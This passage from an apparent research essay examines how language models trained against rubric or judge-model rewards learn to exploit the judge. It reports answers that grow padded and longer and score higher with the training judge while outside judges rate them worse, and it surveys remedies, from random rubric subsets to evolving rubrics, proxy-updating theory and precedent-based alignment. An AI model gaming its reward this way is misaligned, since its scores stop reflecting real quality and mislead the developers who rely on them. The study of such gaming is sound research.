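Yang and colleagues found the same curve with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to medical questions not in the training set. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

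Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's items at every training step, using the same subset for all answers to a question so that the scores stay comparable. A stock summary that satisfies "well organized" then earns points for it only on the steps that include this item. With half the items removed, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1 percent in medicine, compared with 28.2 when all items were kept, and 57.4 percent in science, compared with 50.4. But the best score at any point in training hardly changed, and in science the score still fell by 16.4 points afterward, compared with 21.5 when all items were kept.

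Random subsets of the list make an item harder to exploit, but they can't protect an attribute that the list omits. The stronger judge in this study also graded against rubrics, so the declining curve mostly shows the training judge's errors and might not show the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics.

If holistic scoring depends more on the judge, the choice of judge should affect the results, and it did in *Judging the Judges* (2026). Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model under five judges, each of which read the same medical rubrics and gave one overall score. The untrained model scored 25.7 percent on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 29.6 and 33.9 percent. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did.

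Averaging two judges didn't beat the better of them. The judges in one pair led to scores of 29.6 and 33.8 percent when used separately and 30.7 percent when averaged. The researchers got their best result, 36.4 percent, from a different pair by weighting each judge by its confidence and ignoring the answers on which the two disagreed most.

Ignoring disagreement has a drawback that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, since one judge may be right about a danger that the other has missed. If only one judge counts damage to the plumber's reputation as harm, their scores will differ most on the drafts that smear the plumber. If the gap is wide enough, the method will discard those drafts, and training won't use the scores that counted the harm.

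Overall scores also did not stop the answers from growing longer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97 percent of the trained model's answers reached a cap of roughly 4,000 characters, compared with 4 percent before training. The effect was smaller with other judges, but average length rose under all four that Liu and colleagues measured this way. An explicit length penalty brought the average close to its original level without lowering the HealthBench score. In this case, the developers had to name length and add it to the reward separately, even though the length of every answer was visible to the judge.

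### A judge outside the training loop

In these studies, training had never rewarded the model for scoring well with the judges that exposed the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel that gave overall ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* relied mainly on the physicians' criteria, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked one at a time, and used overall comparisons only as a second test. An itemized test could therefore also detect the harm, as long as its items differed from the ones in training. The test's independence from training may matter more than whether it gives one verdict or many.

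Overall verdicts from independent judges can also conflict. In the second test, two judges compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on itemized sums, without seeing any rubric. Each judged 300 pairs per subject:

| Subject and judge | Preferred untrained model | No clear preference | Preferred trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 |
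| Medicine, GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 |
| Science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| Science, GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |

Both judges leaned towards the untrained model in medicine, but they favoured different models in science. The trained model's science answers were more complete and less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length. When it applied separate criteria to answers from the same models, it failed nearly all the trained model's answers for including material that didn't help. A judge could therefore detect padding and still prefer the padded answer. Whether such an answer is better may depend on whether the reader wants a survey or a quick reply, which the instruction to the judges didn't specify.

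These results support using a holistic judge to check a model trained on something else, but they don't show that the judge would stay reliable as a training target. Mahmoud and colleagues never trained a model to raise their panel's overall ratings, so their study doesn't show how long concise and accurate answers would have kept getting higher ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did use a holistic judge to supply the reward. An outside judge still found most of the medical damage to the smaller model, while a relative of the training judge found almost none.

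A developer can use an outside judge to decide when to stop training, but this also optimizes the model for that judge's score to some extent. Yang and colleagues consulted their judge about 30 times in a run of 600 steps. Picking the best of 30 versions of a model optimizes much less strongly than adjusting the model to the judge's score at every step, so it should leave the judge's blind spots mostly unexploited. Stopping early wouldn't prevent the losses that appear in the first 50 steps unless the developer stopped almost immediately.

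## Can a criterion be kept open while training goes on?

In those experiments, evaluators outside the training loop found the damage, but the criteria that supplied the reward mostly stayed the same. Courts and regulators, by contrast, often have to apply words that nobody could define in advance, and they keep deciding what those words require as new cases arrive.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart describes two ways to set a general standard and settle its details later. A legislature may want an industry to charge only a "fair rate" but know that conditions vary too much for a single rule, so it leaves the details to an agency that knows the industry. The agency hears arguments in something like a judicial inquiry and announces what counts as a fair rate, and penalties can wait until it has done so. With a standard like "due care", people have to judge for themselves how much care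 a situation calls for, and they may learn only from a court, after an accident, that they took too little. If later courts treat the court's decision as a precedent, it specifies the standard much as an agency's regulation would.

Due care needs this treatment because nobody can fully foresee what a precaution will require people to give up. Hart notes that stopping, looking and listening sacrifices almost nothing unless the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. By contrast, a legislature can ban killing in advance and list the exceptions, because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life.

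Unlike the agency and the court, a fixed judge decides its millionth case with the same weights and instructions as its first, and nobody has considered the cases in between. If it interprets "harmful" as physical harm on the first day of training, it will still leave out the plumber's reputation on the last. "Due care" stays open because people keep deciding what it covers, but nobody makes those decisions when a fixed judge applies a vague instruction.

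### Choosing a new proxy at every step

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of continuing supervision. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react. Against the worst possible robot, the person can do no better than switch it off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the proxy. They also assume that utility is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources.

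Theorem 3 gives a way to build the proxy. If it can include J attributes, the person picks the J most sensitive ones, meaning those that yield the most extra utility per unit of resources. The proxy is then true utility calculated with all other attributes held at their present levels. Any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state, because resources move from attributes that yield less utility per unit to attributes that yield more.

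The designers of the ranked feed that started at (1, 2, 6, 7) chose the right proxy but kept it too long. With a budget of squares, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. That gives 0.50 for revenue, 0.25 for engagement quality, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being, so their proxy was exactly the one Theorem 3 prescribes. On the path described earlier, it remains the prescribed proxy until revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at about 4.79 and well-being is at 5.59. Utility is then 19.95 out of a possible 20. The guarantee ends there because three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, which leaves no single most sensitive pair.

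Under Proposition 4, if the robot moves at a speed below ε and the person steps in after every interval δ, the world can move by at most εδ in between. Utility is certain to rise if this distance keeps the world within the region where Theorem 3 holds and the robot does not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy. In practice, the interval may have to be short. One run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 20 points of appropriateness in its first 50 steps, so a developer who reviewed the rubric every 100 steps would have been too late to prevent that loss.

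These steps guarantee improvement but not the best result. Proposition 5 shows that the best state can be reached under the further assumption that the robot can hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. The person repeatedly gives it a proxy containing the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the feed, the robot might first lower well-being from 5.59 and raise revenue from 4.79 until both were at 5.20. Two more such trades would bring all four attributes to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard in practice, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

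Theorem 3 still relies on the list. Utility depends on L attributes, and the person has to compare them all to know which are most sensitive. Designers who had never thought of community well-being couldn't tell when it had become urgent. Someone who overlooked the fall when writing the first medicines checklist may overlook it again when revising the checklist.

But the person needs to know much less than someone who writes a proxy once and for all. The proof uses utility only near the current state, so the person doesn't need to rank remote states that nobody has thought about. Diminishing returns also help, because they make an attribute's sensitivity rise as the attribute gets worse. Neglected attributes should therefore become easier to notice, if someone looks at the outcomes and not just the score.

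Open texture raises a further difficulty, because Theorem 3 uses the same utility function at every step, whereas Hart's town council makes its aim more definite with each decision. If people's ranking of states changes between steps, every step can be an improvement by the ranking they hold at the time, and the world can still end up worse by the ranking they started with.

### Contracts about events that nobody can describe

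Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts, which rarely specify what should happen in every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention three reasons: unintended errors, difficulty with enforcement, and the effort of thinking and drafting. The parties may also be unable to describe some events in advance, and economists disagree about how much this matters.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that being unable to describe possible outcomes in advance may not matter at all. For example, two firms might be unable to describe the product they will develop together, yet know what profits and costs are possible and how likely each is. They can then write the contract in terms of these payoffs and fill in the physical details later, as long as the contract gives both firms a reason to report truthfully.

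By analogy, developers wouldn't need to describe future answers if they knew how much good or harm was at stake and someone reliable filled in the details later. Training with a fixed judge has no such later step. The argument also assumes that the parties can foresee their payoffs. Hart's council can at best guess how it will weigh children's enjoyment of toy cars against quiet, because it hasn't yet decided.

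*Undescribable Events* (2006), by Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli, presents a harder case. Two people who want to insure each other understand an event and know its probability and consequences, but every finite description of it leaves out something that matters to them. This is close to McDowell's view of words like "cruel", and if "harmful" is such a word, no finite rubric will come close to capturing it.

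However, this result depends on an unusual kind of probability where the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases need not add up to the probability of the whole. With ordinary probabilities, a long enough description can approximate the event as closely as one likes. But the description might have to be extremely long, and training could still favor answers that exploit the rare cases it gets wrong.

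Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract and argue that people manage with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply the unwritten terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in their path, even if the contract mentions only boxes. A judge model trained on human writing can supply some of these implied terms, as the judge that applied the broad principles about humanity did. But courts supply them one dispute at a time, and people can appeal against a reading or change the law.

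### Rubrics that change with the model

Several recent methods revise rubrics in response to the answers that a model gives or might give. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes one that adds items at every training step. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It writes new weighted items for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight items. One of the resulting items is that answers should avoid "over-enumeration", a fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics encouraged.

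The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the added items. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the model trained on fixed human-written rubrics had a win rate of 46.4 percent. The added items raised it to 55.0 percent. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric instead resulted in 44.4 percent, so it seems to matter that the new items respond to particular answers. On Arena-Hard, another test, the added items raised the win rate from 52.4 to 56.5 percent.

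Much of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rate was 28.2 percent for the untrained model, 28.0 percent after training with the fixed rubrics, and 30.4 percent after training with the added items.

The researchers motivate their method with a proposition about the direction in which training pushes the model. The push from the rubric and the push from the true reward differ by at most the total weight of the missing criteria, times a factor that depends on the model. If the fall is the only criterion missing from the medicines checklist, adding it reduces this limit to zero. The proof assumes a complete set of true criteria, so it relies on the same kind of list as the omission models. It also doesn't cover adding an item that is not one of the true criteria.

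The method also has a practical limit. Its instructions allow the comparing model to add only items based on one of the answers, so if no answer mentions the fall, the rubric won't include it.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, revised rubrics while training a model that searches the web and writes long reports. A language model wrote some items at the start with the help of a web search, and these stayed in place throughout. At each training step, the language model was given the current answers and the material behind them, and it wrote new items. Some rewarded good points that the rubric had missed, and others penalized bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. Training without the new items lowered the average score on three tests by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

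The revisions didn't depend on a stronger model. In a shorter run, the 8-billion-parameter model that training had started from both wrote and applied the rubrics. The average score still rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when larger models did this work. To write new items in the shorter run, the model was given only the final answers, not the searches that led to them.

To limit computation, Shao and colleagues kept only the new items on which the current answers' scores differed most, and deleted any on which all the answers scored the same. An item that every answer fails has no effect on that training step anyway. But this rule could delete a new item about the fall because every answer had ignored it.

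In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised rubrics before training, much as Hart's agency settles a fair rate before anyone is penalized. One model writes a bad answer that meets every item in the rubric, a separate judge confirms the fault, and a third model repairs the rubric. In one of their examples, a rubric about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

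After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Training on the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. This procedure would probably have caught the false claim about paracetamol that the medicines checklist misses, because any competent judge would recognize the fault.

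A rubric can also fail because the judge gives credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) deleted everything that satisfied a particular rubric item from each of 1,000 answers. One judge still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had done so before the deletion, and a newer one in 69.8 percent. Their method makes the judge check separately that the required content is present. Between stages of training, it also gives more weight to the kinds of items that the model often fails, and it rewrites unclear items. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

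These rewrites may clarify an item but not change what it requires. Fan and Yoon restrict them this way to keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. The whole method, which also rewards answers from which another model can recover the relevant facts, raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with an unchanging judge. But the restriction also prevents rewrites from adding a requirement that the original rubric omitted.

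None of these methods keeps a criterion open in Hart's sense. When the rubric changes during training, the proxy changes too and can respond to what the model does, in line with Theorem 3. But the changes come from a language model whose weights and instructions stay the same, so the fixed judge has been replaced by a fixed pair of models, one that writes rubric items and one that applies them. This can be an improvement for omissions that almost anyone would recognize, such as the fall. With the letters to the widower, however, the rubric-writing model would apply its own reading of "harmless", without a person making the decision.

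### Precedents alongside principles

Courts also treat a decision in one case as precedent for later ones, which these methods hardly do. Each new item in *DR Tulu* applies to only one question. The algorithm in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, as written, creates a new set of items at every step.

Caputo's 2025 law journal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes combining a constitution's principles with a growing body of precedents. People would choose principles and then decide sample cases that a language model had generated from those principles. Their decisions would fill in the open texture of the principles, and higher-ranking principles would help settle conflicts between the others.

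The proposal builds on a project at the University of Washington. The researchers collected legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts what would change their view of how an AI system should reply, such as whether many of the people affected were children. A language model then varied these details in the cases, and members of the public judged possible replies. Versions of the widower's case might differ in whether he can stop the letters, whether he still sees his friends, and whether his wife had agreed to them. Each verdict would be a decision in Hart's sense, because people would make it with the facts in front of them.

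Precedents also need interpretation, because any two cases are alike in endless ways. Caputo takes this objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A judge model that had seen the verdict on the widower would still have to work out whether it applied to a child who receives letters in a dead parent's voice. The boy who watched his father take off his hat in church had the same difficulty. Caputo proposes using principles to indicate which similarities matter and cases to show what the principles require. When Caputo drafted the article in 2024, nobody had trained a language model on such a collection of cases.

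The number of cases is another obstacle. A training run can produce more than a million answers, and people can decide only a tiny fraction of them, so someone has to pick out the unsettled ones. Disagreement among several judge models is an obvious sign of an unsettled case, but it would miss any case where all the models apply the same narrow reading of the criterion.

### Texts that their authors expect to revise

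Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they want their models to follow, and both texts leave room for interpretation. In the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, judgment might be unreliable, or flexibility would encourage manipulation. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on helping create weapons that could cause mass casualties, resemble Hart's rule against killing.

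Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to adopt the reading that makes the document most coherent, considering the wording and Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases. Those views therefore serve much like precedents. Anthropic also expects to revise the document and thinks parts will probably look mistaken in hindsight.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Under its 2025 versions, the model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with the letter or the implied intent of a higher-ranking one. OpenAI illustrates many of the spec's principles with examples of good and bad replies and publishes dated revisions.

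So people at both companies keep deciding what the words require. But a revised text changes a model's training only once developers use it to produce new training data or rewards. If a training run uses one version of the text from start to finish, a judge that reads it is still fixed. The interval δ in Proposition 4 is then the time between revisions, which may be months. Damage that appears in the first 50 steps would go uncorrected until the next version unless someone watching stopped the run.
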